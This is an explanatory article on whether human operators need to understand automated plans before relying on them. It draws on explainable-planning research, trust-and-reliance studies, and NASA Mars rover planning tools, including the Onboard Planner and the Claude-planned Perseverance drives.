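# Whether operators must understand an automated plan before relying on it

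## What does it mean to understand an automated plan?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which software takes a description of a situation and a goal, and returns a series of actions for getting from the situation to the goal. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) lists warehouse robots, freight routing, medical treatment and search and rescue among its uses. In many of these settings, a person decides whether to act on the plan. For example, a dispatcher approves the route, a doctor signs off on the treatment, or a controller lets the drone fly on. "Operator" here means whoever approves, carries out or supervises the plan and is accountable for the result.

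Many people hold that operators must understand a plan before they rely on it, and few would dispute this as stated, partly because it is vague. A person might understand several different things about a plan, and "must" can express either a prediction about how people behave or a judgement about how they should behave.

### A planning problem

The software, or planner, needs a starting state, a goal, and a set of available actions, each with a cost. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) represents the effects and costs of actions with a transition function, δ(a, s) = (s′, c), where taking action a in state s leads to state s′ and costs c. A plan is a sequence of actions ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ that leads from the starting state to the goal. Its cost is the sum c₁ + … + cₙ, and it is optimal if no other plan reaches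 the goal at a lower cost. Whoever sets up the problem decides whether cost stands for minutes, fuel, money or danger, and a danger that isn't included in the cost doesn't affect the result.

Classical planning, the oldest form of the problem, makes strong assumptions. As Sarwar describes them, the planner has complete knowledge of the world, only the planned actions change it, and each action has one certain outcome. Later methods relax these assumptions, for instance by assigning probabilities to outcomes.

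Suppose a rescue robot at the entrance of a damaged building has to reach a survivor on the far side. It can go north at a cost of 6 or east at a cost of 10. The operator, who is outside, has an outdated map that still shows rubble in the north corridor, although the rubble is gone. On that map, the north route has a cost of 14.

| Route | True cost | Cost on the operator's map |
|---|---|---|
| North | 6 | 14 |
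| East | 10 | 10 |

The planner uses the true costs and returns the north route. The operator, reasoning soundly from incorrect costs, expects the east route and thinks the north route is 4 units worse, when it is actually 4 units better.

Chakraborti and colleagues treat this as a common problem. People judge a plan against their own mental model of the task, so even the best possible plan can look foolish to someone whose model differs from the planner's. They also identify a separate cause of confusion: people have far less computing power than planners. An operator with a perfect map of a four-hundred-room building may still be unable to confirm that the proposed route is the best one. That operator needs help with the reasoning, while the operator with the old map needs a missing fact about a corridor. Researchers have developed different methods of explanation for the two cases.

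### Four things an operator might understand

The most basic kind of understanding is knowing *what the plan will do*, for example that the robot will take the north corridor, turn right at the end and arrive after 6 units. An operator can usually learn this by reading the plan, provided it is legible, meaning that a person can follow its steps and structure in the time available. A week's schedule for forty vehicles may not be legible in this sense, though a two-step route is.

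Understanding a plan can also mean knowing *why the planner chose it over the alternatives*. Chakraborti and colleagues set a usefully strict standard for this. When someone asks "why this plan?" or "why not that one?", an explanation succeeds if the person can verify that the rival plan either fails or is no better. By that standard, telling the robot's operator that "north is optimal" is not enough. The operator understands the choice only after learning that north costs 6, because only then can the operator compare 6 with 10.

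*How the planner works* is a separate question. The robot's planner might extend partial routes outward from the entrance, shortest first, until one reaches the survivor. A person could know this procedure by heart and still not know why the robot is heading north, because the reason is in the map. With the old map, the same procedure would have sent the robot east.

The last thing an operator can understand is *when the planner fails*. The robot's planner fails when its map is out of date, or when it assigns no penalty to something that matters, such as an unstable ceiling. An operator can learn this from experience without knowing the algorithm, just as a driver learns which junctions a navigation system gets wrong. But it can also depend on knowing how the algorithm works, as a case from drone traffic shows.

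A display is transparent to the extent that it discloses what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. Zou and Borst work at Delft University of Technology on software that reroutes drones around crewed aircraft near airports. Their paper *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (2026) sorts such disclosures into seven categories under three headings. Operational transparency covers the proposed solution, its purpose and its expected outcomes. Engineering transparency covers the other solutions the algorithm explored, the cost values it gave them, and the computation itself. Domain transparency sits between the two and covers the constraints any solution must meet, such as battery range, wind and the minimum safe distance between aircraft.

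The taxonomy's three categories match the four kinds of understanding unevenly. What the plan will do falls under operational transparency, and how the planner works falls under engineering. Why the planner chose this plan falls under all three. For a rerouted drone, the answer is partly that the old path would have led to a conflict (operational), partly that the battery rules out a longer detour (domain), and partly that the algorithm calculated that the remaining candidates were slower (engineering). The taxonomy has no category for when the planner fails, which is reasonable because it organises information around one solution on a screen, whereas a failure pattern shows up over many. But Zou and Borst sketch how an operator might diagnose a single failure. If the software finds no new route, the operator looks first at the conflict that prompted the search, then at constraints such as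 a strong headwind, and only then at the algorithm, whose grid of possible waypoints may be too coarse to fit a path between two obstacles. An operator couldn't find that last fault without some idea of how the planner works.

Zou and Borst asked twelve air traffic controllers and twelve drone experts to rate how useful twenty items of information would be in a simple scenario, a crowded one and one in which the automation failed. Both groups rated operational information well above engineering information. "I don't think how it finds this route is useful," one controller wrote. More than a quarter of the controllers would never display the algorithm's inner workings. Average interest in those workings rose when the automation failed, but for engineering information the only statistically significant difference between scenarios was among controllers, between the failure scenario and the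 crowded one.

This is fairly thin evidence about preferences, because the participants answered a questionnaire and never supervised any traffic with the displays. What people want to see is also a poor guide to what they would understand, since a screen can show a great deal without helping its reader understand it. The preference still makes sense, though. As long as the routes look sound, the controller's job is to check that aircraft stay apart, and knowing the search procedure helps little with that.

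People need to understand different things about a plan depending on their jobs. Chakraborti and colleagues separate the end user from the person who builds the model of the task and the person who writes the algorithm, and note that the last two often share no expertise. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) draws a similar distinction in its 2024 guidance on machine learning. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want to know in detail how a system works internally so that they can find its limits and trace its errors. Pilots and controllers want to anticipate what it will do and follow its decisions, at a level of detail and a speed that suit their work. In the robot's case, the developer may know the search procedure line by line, the certifier may know how often it failed in a thousand trial buildings, and the operator may know that this particular building has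 a weak staircase. Together they understand the plan rather well, but the requirement that "the plan must be understandable" doesn't specify whether the operator alone must understand it.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the research on operators measures their trust, and those results should not be read as results about use. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of work on how people come to depend on machines, describes a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust comes near the start of that chain and reliance at the end. Here, trust means the operator's belief that the planner will serve the operator's goals (Lee and See, more strictly, call it an attitude that rests on beliefs), and reliance means acting on the plan, whatever the operator believes about it.

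Trust and reliance do not always go together. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Self-confidence also matters. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they did not. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system without trusting it much.

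Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance on automation when a complete understanding of it is impractical. On this view, people routinely rely on automation they don't fully understand. Their trust can rest on performance (what the automation has done so far), process (whether its methods seem suited to the job) or purpose (what its designers built it for). Knowing the process comes close to knowing how the planner works, and an operator can learn from a long record of performance when the planner fails. But none of the three explains an individual plan, so an operator can trust the planner a great deal without understanding why it chose a particular plan over another.

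Operators can trust automation too much or too little. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, still lists both errors among difficulties that AI brings to aviation.

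The corresponding terms for behaviour are *appropriate reliance*, which is following good plans and rejecting bad ones; *overreliance*, which is following a plan the operator should have rejected; and *underreliance*, which is rejecting a plan the operator should have followed. The robot's operator shows underreliance by overruling the planner and sending the robot east, even though the decision was sensible given the map. If the north corridor collapses an hour later, approving the next northward plan without thinking would be overreliance.

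Counting an operator's mistakes can be a misleading way to score their reliance on a planner. Suppose the planner gets 95 plans in 100 right. An operator who approves everything makes five mistakes without exercising any judgement. A second operator, who rejects four of the bad plans and six good ones, makes seven. But if following a bad plan can kill someone and rejecting a good one wastes ten minutes, the second operator is better. Raees and Papangelis favour defining appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They warn that neither a trust questionnaire nor a rate of agreement with the software can measure this. They found only 22 studies since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of those tested novices.

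### Three claims in one sentence

With these terms in place, "operators must understand a plan before relying on it" comes apart into three claims.

- Acceptance: operators will not use plans they do not understand.
- Performance: operators who do use such plans will use them badly, following bad ones and rejecting good ones more often than they would if they understood.
- Permission: operators ought not to rely on plans they do not understand, whatever they are inclined to do and however well it tends to turn out.

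Any one of these can hold when the other two don't, but people easily confuse them because each seems to support the others.

Suppose the rescue service buys the robot and most of its operators refuse to use it because it keeps proposing routes that make no sense on their maps. A few colleagues understand it no better but use it anyway, and they do well because the planner is reliable and sounds an alarm when its map is out of date. Years of trials support the planner, so nobody could fault them for relying on it. In this case the acceptance claim is true, but the performance and permission claims are false.

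Hardly any drivers who use a navigation app know why it recommends one road over another, yet people use these apps every day, so the acceptance claim is false in this case. Suppose that drivers who did know would catch more of the app's errors, and that those who don't sometimes sit in traffic they could have avoided. Then the performance claim is true. Yet it would be odd to say that a driver did wrong by relying on the app without understanding it, when the error delays only that driver, by fifteen minutes.

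Whether someone is permitted to rely on a plan can also be a separate question. Suppose a doctor willingly follows a planner's treatment schedules without understanding why it chooses them, and catches its rare mistakes as reliably as any colleague who has studied it. A patient asks why she is getting this course of treatment and not the one her sister had, and the doctor cannot say. If patients are entitled to an answer, the doctor has failed this one, despite an excellent record. One may doubt that patients have this entitlement, but that is a question about what doctors owe patients, and counting good and bad decisions would not settle it.

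So the claims need different evidence. The claim about acceptance requires a record of what operators do when they are free to refuse, since their reports of trust will not settle it. The claim about performance requires trials that mix good and bad plans, because a trial with only good plans cannot reveal overreliance. The claim about permission requires an argument about responsibility, to which the facts about acceptance and performance are relevant but not decisive. The claims may also concern different kinds of understanding. The operators who shun the robot want to know why it goes north. To catch its mistakes, they would probably gain more from knowing when it fails. The doctor needs reasons that will make sense to someone else.

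## What happened when Mars rover teams were given automated plans?

The best evidence on whether people refuse plans they do not understand comes from cases where refusing is easy, as it was for the staff who planned each day for NASA's Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. From January 2004 they had software that could plan a rover's whole day automatically, but they rarely used that feature. Two decades later, the team for a newer rover, Perseverance, began using a program on Mars that rearranges the rover's daily schedule without human approval, and it has remained in use apart from short breaks. Operators seem to have rejected plans they could not follow and later welcomed plans they could not see, but much else changed in between, including what the software decided and what the staff had to approve.

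### MAPGEN on Spirit and Opportunity

Spirit and Opportunity, two rovers looking for signs of ancient water at distant sites on Mars, each needed a new plan every Martian day. According to *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, the ground team had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, choose scientific goals, build a plan, convert it into commands and send it. Scientists requested more observations than the rover had time or energy for, so that none of its capacity would be wasted. One staff member, the Tactical Activity Planner, then had to turn the requests into a schedule that fitted the rover's resources and broke none of its safety rules.

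MAPGEN, the program that helped with this job, stored a plan as a set of activities joined by constraints. Some constraints came from the rover, such as a rule against moving the arm while driving. Scientists added others each day, such as a requirement to take several readings of the atmosphere at least thirty minutes apart. MAPGEN added the rest during planning. For example, if the arm and the wheels could not move together, the software picked which would move first and kept to that order.

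Every plan had to be approved at a meeting before the team turned it into commands. The Tactical Activity Planner presented the plan, and scientists and mission specialists criticised it. If all went well, the plan was accepted, sometimes with small changes. The presenter therefore had to understand the plan well enough to defend it and sign it off. In early user tests, people found a plan that MAPGEN had built all at once too hard to analyse, especially when time was short.

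Users asked to choose how much to automate, and MAPGEN gave them three commands. "Plan all" left everything to the software, which searched for the schedule with the most science. "Plan selected goals" fitted a few requests into the schedule so far. "Place selected goals" tried to put a single activity near a time the operator chose. Operators could also drag an activity along the timeline, and MAPGEN kept it within its permitted range and changed the rest of the plan as little as possible.

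"Plan all" worked well by its own measure, producing plans with close to the largest possible number of observations, but operators rarely used it. Its plans tended to have no intuitive structure, which "made it difficult" for operators to explain them at the meeting, according to one version of the paper, or "did not allow" them to, according to another. The plans also did not reflect preferences that nobody had encoded. Operators mostly chose "plan selected goals" and built the day's plan in small pieces, adjusting and understanding each one before adding the next.

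This gives the acceptance claim some support, since the operators had a working tool, were free to refuse it, and did. But they had two reasons for refusing, and Bresina and colleagues, who built MAPGEN, do not say how much each mattered or how often anyone used the command. An operator who understood a complete plan might still have rejected it because it scheduled a spectrometer reading at 15:00 when the scientists wanted it near noon. MAPGEN could store the rule that the reading must fall between 10:00 and 15:00, but it had only a crude way to store the preference for noon.

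The operators also had to satisfy the scientists, who had asked for more than the rover could do. Any full plan left out some requests, so even an operator willing to trust a plan without understanding it would have had to justify it at the meeting to the scientists whose observations were missing. Operators therefore had to understand a plan before they could use it. Their refusals may reflect the mission's approval process as much as what operators will tolerate when they answer only to themselves.

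The operators were still willing to use automation. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) reports that MAPGEN was still producing the daily plans for both rovers more than two years into the mission. Using "plan selected goals" repeatedly led to a result similar to that of "plan all", so the operators ended up relying on schedules similar to the ones they had refused, after watching them take shape. They knew which requests they had just added and what had moved to make room, without having to study the search procedure.

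### Why operators ignored MAPGEN's explanations

When an activity would not fit, MAPGEN could show why by displaying the smallest set of constraints that could not all hold together. Suppose a drive cannot start before 9:00 and lasts two hours, and MAPGEN has put it ahead of an arm reading that lasts ninety minutes. The operator then tries to add a photograph that has to follow the reading and start by noon. The photograph does not fit because the reading cannot finish before 12:30. Six constraints produce this conflict, and removing any one of them would resolve it.

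Operators found such sets useful when they were editing the scientists' constraints. But once a plan was under construction, only the developers looked at them, to debug the software. By then a set could contain hundreds of constraints, too many for operators to read when they had a meeting to prepare for.

The sets grew so large partly because each activity consisted of many smaller steps. If the length of the drive mattered to a conflict, the set listed every step that contributed to that length. It also included the orderings that MAPGEN had chosen, which the operator had never seen. Building plans in small pieces helped operators understand them but made failures harder to explain. MAPGEN arranged the existing activities without regard to the constraints on the next one, so its earlier choices of order often conflicted with the new activity.

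Bresina and colleagues called the need for better explanations the clearest lesson of the mission, and worked on two ways to shorten the sets of constraints. First, they replaced an activity's internal steps with a single statement of how long it lasted. Then they merged chains of durations and scientists' constraints, which the operator should already know, into one item, so that MAPGEN's hidden choices stood out. On examples from the mission, the two steps together typically shrank a set about tenfold, which would reduce three hundred constraints to thirty, still a lot to take in. Some of the remaining constraints involved distant parts of the plan. The developers also worried that a merged item might confuse users, so they proposed letting users expand it again. They did not report trying the shorter versions on operators.

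Operators also had questions that a list of conflicting constraints would not answer, such as what they would have to give up to let the rover drive further, or which parts of an oversized panorama would still fit.

### Copilot and Crosscheck

The planners of Curiosity, which landed in 2012, went back to building schedules by hand and made cautious estimates of how long activities would take. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) reports that Curiosity's activities took 28% less time on average than predicted. The rover sat idle for much of the leftover time.

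NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs Perseverance, wanted to avoid this waste. When the rover landed in February 2021, the ground team already had an automated scheduler, Copilot, and a companion tool, Crosscheck, to explain its results. Yelamanchili, Agrawal and colleagues (2020) considered it crucial to build users' trust because earlier rover missions had used automated scheduling so little. The developers assumed, without testing it, that explanations would produce that trust.

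Copilot schedules activities in order of priority and doesn't move an activity again in that run once it has been placed. This simplification makes the schedule somewhat worse. Copilot also schedules the rover's sleep and the warming of its motors and instruments. Users expect every activity they submit to appear in the schedule, so they mainly want an explanation when an activity is missing.

Crosscheck first finds the earliest point in the priority list at which an activity no longer fits in the plan. Suppose a photograph is sixteenth in priority and does not fit. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with the photograph and only the top eight activities. If the photograph now fits, the obstacle is further down the list, so Crosscheck tries the top twelve. If it still does not fit, Crosscheck tries the top four. Finding the point takes about four runs.

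Crosscheck then works out the times that each kind of constraint would allow. The photograph's start window might run from 10:00 to 12:00, while the drive it has to follow ends at 13:00. The tool would then report that the start window conflicts with the dependency on the drive, and the user could widen the window or move the drive. If no two constraints conflict, Crosscheck looks for groups of three that leave no common time, then larger groups. With realistic plans, it had never needed to go beyond three.

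Crosscheck's three is a great improvement on MAPGEN's hundreds, but the two numbers are counts of different things. MAPGEN listed individual links running through a whole plan, while Crosscheck counts kinds of constraint on one activity, with everything of higher priority already in place. Crosscheck can do this because Copilot never revises an earlier placement, so the user has only one step to examine. The result meets Chakraborti and colleagues' standard for explanation, since users can check for themselves that the schedule they wanted would not have worked.

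Energy shortages are harder to explain, because they may not be caused by any single activity. Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to a given moment, in order from most energy used to least. In one example, warming the wheel motors used about 836,000 watt-seconds and warming the arm 583,000, while nothing else on the list used more than 69,000. The list helps users see where they could save energy, but it may include activities from before the battery was last full, which had nothing to do with the shortage.

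The intended users tried Crosscheck in weekly sessions during its development. Agrawal and colleagues say that in most cases these users could tell what to change from the short notes attached to the missing activities. People without a background in scheduling found some of the terms unfamiliar, and needed to learn that Copilot works in order of priority before they could understand everything on the screen. This is encouraging, but it is the developers' impression, and they give no error rates or comparison with users who lacked the tool.

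### The Onboard Planner

Copilot was also meant as preparation for a scheduler on the rover itself. Before the Onboard Planner took over on 5 October 2023, Perseverance followed a fixed list of instructions, as earlier rovers had. The list set the time of every activity, nap and warm-up, with generous margins, and if a drive finished early the rover waited. Parjan and Gaines's *In OBP We Trust* explains how the new system works. Operators now send the rover a set of activities, each with a priority, an expected duration, the times at which it may start and the other activities it depends on. They also set limits for the whole plan, such as a minimum battery charge. The rover builds its own schedule within these limits, using the same core method as Copilot.

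The planner rebuilds the rover's schedule when the rover wakes, every hour while it is awake, and whenever an activity fails or ends well before or after its expected time. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports 5 to 55 revisions per Martian day, with an average of about 16. Nobody on Earth approves them. Between revisions, a second program starts an activity early if everything it needs is ready, or delays it if, for example, a motor is still too cold.

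An operator who sends such a plan cannot promise that the rover will photograph a certain rock at 11:14, but can say that any photograph will come after the drive and between 11:00 and 13:00. Operators can also write dependencies that keep activities in order without letting one failure cancel the rest of the day's activities. In one test, an engineer forced an activity to fail, and the planner dropped another that required the first to succeed. Two later activities went ahead because their dependencies could be met whether the dropped activity had finished or had never been scheduled.

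### How the team came to rely on it

Development began in 2016 and formal testing in October 2021. By then the team could test with real plans and data from Mars, and rerun past days with the new planner in control. Parjan and Gaines report that the first release satisfied 154 requirements across 32 groups of tests, and that the team found and resolved 57 anomalies. By February 2025, according to Reich and Chien, the totals were 35 groups, 182 test cases and 59 problem reports. Most tests ran in simulation, and the most realistic ones used a near-identical rover on Earth. Heating caused several of the most serious problems, because warm-up times vary through the day and can overlap with the rover's sleep. The team sometimes responded to problems by writing a new rule for operators instead of changing the software.

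*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) describes three trials of the planner on Mars between May and July 2023. In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about thirty minutes, using dummy activities that moved nothing. In the second, it also handled communication sessions, sleep and heating. It first ran real scientific and engineering work in the third trial, for one full Martian day.

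Meanwhile, more than 150 staff attended a seven-session "flight school" with over ten hours of material. In August the team rehearsed the new routine with the rover on Earth, working on days when they would not normally have planned. Once the planner went live, each shift had a specialist who understood how it behaved and helped prepare plans and examine the results. The specialist role ended after about six months, and other engineers took over its duties.

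The first release also kept activities in the order operators had given them. It could stretch, shrink or shift activities within that order, which Waldram compares to an accordion. The second release, complete by May 2024, let the planner change the order within the operators' limits and add optional activities if time and energy allowed. By then the team thought the original restrictions wasted the planner's abilities, and had made lifting them its top strategic priority.

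Staff were taught only some of how the planner worked. Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, warn that experienced operators might expect it to make clever choices about heating and waking time, and be surprised at how "dumb" it is. The team therefore taught them to expect that nine times out of ten an activity will start as early as they have allowed, even if a later start would save energy. For other difficulties, the team preferred to use automation so that operators would not have to study the flight software. Hazelrig and colleagues also found that training alone did not lead the people in charge of operations to fully trust the scheduler. They also needed time to see it work for themselves.

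The operators knew a good deal about the planner. They learned how it tended to behave and some of its weaknesses, and they wrote its limits themselves. They could use Crosscheck to see why the planner had not scheduled an activity, and engineers had another tool that replayed the rover's decisions afterward. But the operators no longer knew the day's schedule in advance.

Chien (2025) reports in *Trusted AI on Mars* that 384 plans had covered 656 Martian days by 25 September 2025, with 10,688 rounds of scheduling. One of those plans covered the day when Perseverance collected the "Sapphire Canyon" sample, which contains possible signs of ancient life. By December 2025, the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 Martian days (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*). The team has gone back to fixed instructions only while the Sun blocked communication with Mars and during a software update. Over one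 stretch of more than 300 Martian days, 96% of the optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the work operators had required.

From October 2023 to early 2025, the mission filed 159 anomaly reports of all kinds. Waldram links 25 of them to the new way of working, using a deliberately broad definition. Six involved failed activities, and the listed causes also total six: one and a half in the planner's software, three and a half in the heating rules, and one in a ground procedure (the halves reflect a shared cause). The heating rules came from new scripts whose output people had to check by hand, which Waldram notes left room for human error. The team caught far more problems on Earth than on Mars, and none forced it to stop using the planner.

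These figures all come from people who built or ran the system, and none of them measures trust. Waldram says that trust followed once operators were used to writing constraints, the developers had checked that their tools encoded those constraints correctly, and the mission was saving time and energy. That is plausible, but the record directly shows only that operators relied on the system. It is harder to judge how much safety a good record proves, especially when a team has spent two years removing faults before the record begins.

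### The routes that Claude planned

In December 2025 JPL tried a different kind of planner: Claude, a general-purpose AI model made by Anthropic. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, on 8 and 10 December, that followed routes Claude planned. Rover drivers normally study images of the terrain and set waypoints for the rover to follow, usually no more than 100 metres apart. This time Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

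Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes the procedure in more detail. Engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. The engineers then ran the commands through the simulation they use every day, which modelled over 500,000 variables to predict the rover's position and any hazards.

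The drivers also reviewed the route themselves and made what Anthropic describes as minor changes. In a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side, they divided the route more precisely than Claude had, because they had ground-level pictures that showed the ripples more clearly. Claude had not seen those pictures. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit in 2009.

JPL's and Anthropic's accounts do not quite agree. JPL describes a route created "without the input of human route planners" and says that Claude worked from the same imagery and data that those planners use. Anthropic says that the drivers had images Claude lacked and used them to change the route. Both organisations had reason to present the drives as a success, so Anthropic's detail is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the company's own model.

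Nobody reports that the drivers asked Claude why it had chosen a particular waypoint, or that they needed to. They could lay the path over a map and compare it with the ground. A few hundred metres of route is far easier to understand than a day of interlocking activities, and the drivers caught the weak spot because they had better information about the terrain. The rover's own navigation was another safeguard. Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Roving on the Edge* that Perseverance has done over 90% of its driving autonomously, steering around obstacles it detects and avoiding zones that human planners have marked as forbidden. Two drives are very few, but unlike the scheduling cases, they include a recorded instance of operators finding a weakness in a particular automated plan before acting on it.

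### How far the cases can be compared

The staff in these cases were approving quite different things.

| System | What the software decided | What people approved |
|---|---|---|
| MAPGEN's "plan all" | Which observations to make, and when | The finished schedule |
| Onboard Planner | When to carry out the requested activities, and later their order and any optional extras | The activities and their limits |
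| Claude | Where the rover would drive | The finished route |

MAPGEN's task was the most contentious because it had to leave out observations that somebody wanted. Perseverance's operators normally submit only what they expect to fit, and at first the Onboard Planner could not change the order of activities. A scientist has much less reason to object when a photograph is taken forty minutes early than when it is dropped. At the approval stage, nobody can ask an operator to defend the structure of a schedule the rover has not yet made.

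The limits also captured more of what people wanted. One of the two complaints about "plan all" was that it ignored unstated preferences. Perseverance's team spent years persuading operators to state their intentions as constraints, and built the planning tools so that operators could practise before the Onboard Planner took over. Hazelrig and colleagues remark that users already know what they want, and that the challenge is getting them to say so early. Operators may have later accepted automated plans partly because the plans were better.

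The algorithms also differ. Perseverance's scheduler places activities one at a time in order of priority, which is easier to follow than MAPGEN's search through many combinations, so Perseverance's operators may well understand their planner better than MAPGEN's operators understood theirs. If so, the difference between the missions has less to do with operators learning to accept plans they don't understand than it first appears.

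The two teams also weren't equally free to refuse automated planning. A MAPGEN operator could ignore "plan all" on any day and still produce a good plan with the same program. On Perseverance, the whole mission adopted the Onboard Planner. The mission could have gone back, but only by maintaining two sets of tools and procedures, which Waldram says would have confused staff and raised the risk of errors in the commands. The Onboard Planner's continued use is therefore weaker evidence of what individual operators would choose.

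Still, the Onboard Planner counts against the broadest version of the acceptance claim. For two years, skilled people responsible for a unique rover worth billions of dollars have relied on schedules they could not predict. They knew what the rover was allowed to do, roughly how it would behave within those limits, and where it tended to go wrong. This suggests that operators can do without knowing the schedule in advance if they understand its limits. It does not prove this, because the operators also had long testing, careful training, an expert on each shift and a visible gain in energy, and nobody ran the rover with one of these missing. A cleaner test would have been possible in 2004, by giving the MAPGEN operators a "plan all" button that satisfied all their preferences and seeing whether they still avoided it.

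## How can a planner explain its plan?

When an activity would not fit in the plan, MAPGEN listed so many constraints that only its developers read them. Researchers have since developed ways to give operators shorter explanations that include more of what they want to know.

| Method | What it needs | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanation | The alternative the operator has in mind | How that alternative compares with the plan |
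| Model reconciliation | A model of what the operator believes | Which beliefs to correct |
| Plan-property dependencies | A list of things the operator might want | What they would have to give up to get another of them |
| Abstraction | Two plans of different cost | Which constraint causes the difference |
| Subgoals | A division of the task into parts | Which part each action serves |

### Trying the operator's alternative

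People who ask why a planner chose a plan often have another plan in mind. A contrastive explanation tells them why the planner chose this plan instead of that one. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes a method that turns the operator's alternative into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner solves the constrained problem, and the operator compares the new plan with the original and can then add another constraint.

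Suppose the rescue robot's operator asks why it isn't going east. The planner rules out the north corridor, plans again and returns the east route at a cost of 10, compared with 6 for the north route. This answer is correct, but it may not satisfy an operator whose map gives the north route a cost of 14. The operator now knows that the planner's cost for the north corridor differs from the map's, but not why.

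Replanning can also fail to find an alternative. Sarwar applies the method to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change. Users can ask, for example, for a plan that leaves out an action or delays it until a certain time. For such systems, no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists, so an alternative may exist even if the planner doesn't find one. Sarwar therefore adds a separate analysis that tries to prove that no plan exists within set bounds.

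Sometimes the operator has thought of a route that the planner should have found. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues gave a planner ten seconds to work out how a robot should reach a shelf. They then asked, as a user might, why the robot did not go round the table on the left. The software ran the planner for longer and, after about thirty seconds, got a route like the one they had suggested. It reported that the planner had run out of time. From this, the operator can learn something about when the planner fails.

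Brandão and colleagues showed four explanations of this general kind to 29 experienced roboticists, whose median satisfaction was 6 out of 7. The same people gave a median of 4 to the way their usual planners explain failures. Three of them said that the time-limit explanation should also cover why the other route took longer to find. The study did not test what the roboticists had understood.

Contrastive explanations can be much shorter than full ones. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies software that chooses its actions using stored goals, beliefs and preferences. In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation contains six reasons, including that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to the coffee shop's. If the user asks why it didn't take a colleague's card instead, the explanation contains only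 two of those reasons: its own card was available, and it prefers to use its own.

Winikoff also showed people explanations from a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, and analysed 104 responses. Participants who read contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who read full ones. But neither group trusted the systems significantly more than people who got no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, participants who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than those who got no explanation.

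An explanation that contrasts a plan with an alternative has to use the right alternative. One explanation compared using a spatula to flip a pancake with throwing the pancake, and so left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants preferred the full explanation, and Winikoff suspects that throwing the pancake had never occurred to them. Letting users name the alternative avoids this problem but gives them more to do. Brandão and colleagues point out that it is hard to draw a movement that a robot can perform. When one requested movement would have made the robot hit an object behind it, the software had to find the nearest possible movement and check whether the user meant that.

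### Correcting the operator's model

Model reconciliation deals with the operator who cannot see why the north route costs only 6. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, compare two models of the task: the robot's, M<sup>R</sup>, and the human's, M<sup>H</sup>. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The robot's plan needs explaining when

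C(π, M<sup>R</sup>) = C\*(M<sup>R</sup>) but C(π, M<sup>H</sup>) > C\*(M<sup>H</sup>).

The plan is the best one in the robot's model but not in the human's model, M<sup>H</sup>. An explanation is a set of corrections that turns M<sup>H</sup> into a new model, M′, in which π is the best plan, so that C(π, M′) = C\*(M′). To find the smallest set, the software starts from the human's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then larger groups, until the plan is the best one in the corrected model.

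Suppose the rescue operator's map has two errors besides the old rubble in the north corridor. It shows a storeroom door as open when the door has jammed shut, and it does not show a hole in the west stairs.

| Correction to the map | North | East | Is north the best route? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 10 | No |
| The storeroom door has jammed | 14 | 10 | No |
| The west stairs have a hole | 14 | 10 | No |
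| The north corridor is clear | 6 | 10 | Yes |

The software tells the operator only that the north corridor is clear, because that fact is enough for the operator to work out that north is better. The operator needn't hear about the storeroom or the stairs.

The share of errors that an explanation must correct depends on the task. When Chakraborti and colleagues put ten errors into the human's model in block-stacking problems, correcting two or three was enough to explain a plan. In delivery problems with five errors, the software had to correct four or all five. The search for corrections also slows sharply as the number of errors grows. In one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three errors and nearly two hours with ten.

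A short explanation may stop working when the user learns something else. Chakraborti and colleagues describe a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves. Its user thinks it can move without doing either, so tucking the arm looks like a waste of time. At first, it is enough to explain that the robot can't move until its arm is tucked. But if the user later learns that the body must be lowered too, and doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the body, the plan seems to lack a step. A longer explanation that included this effect of tucking the arm would still work. There may also be several equally short explanations, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users do not value them equally.

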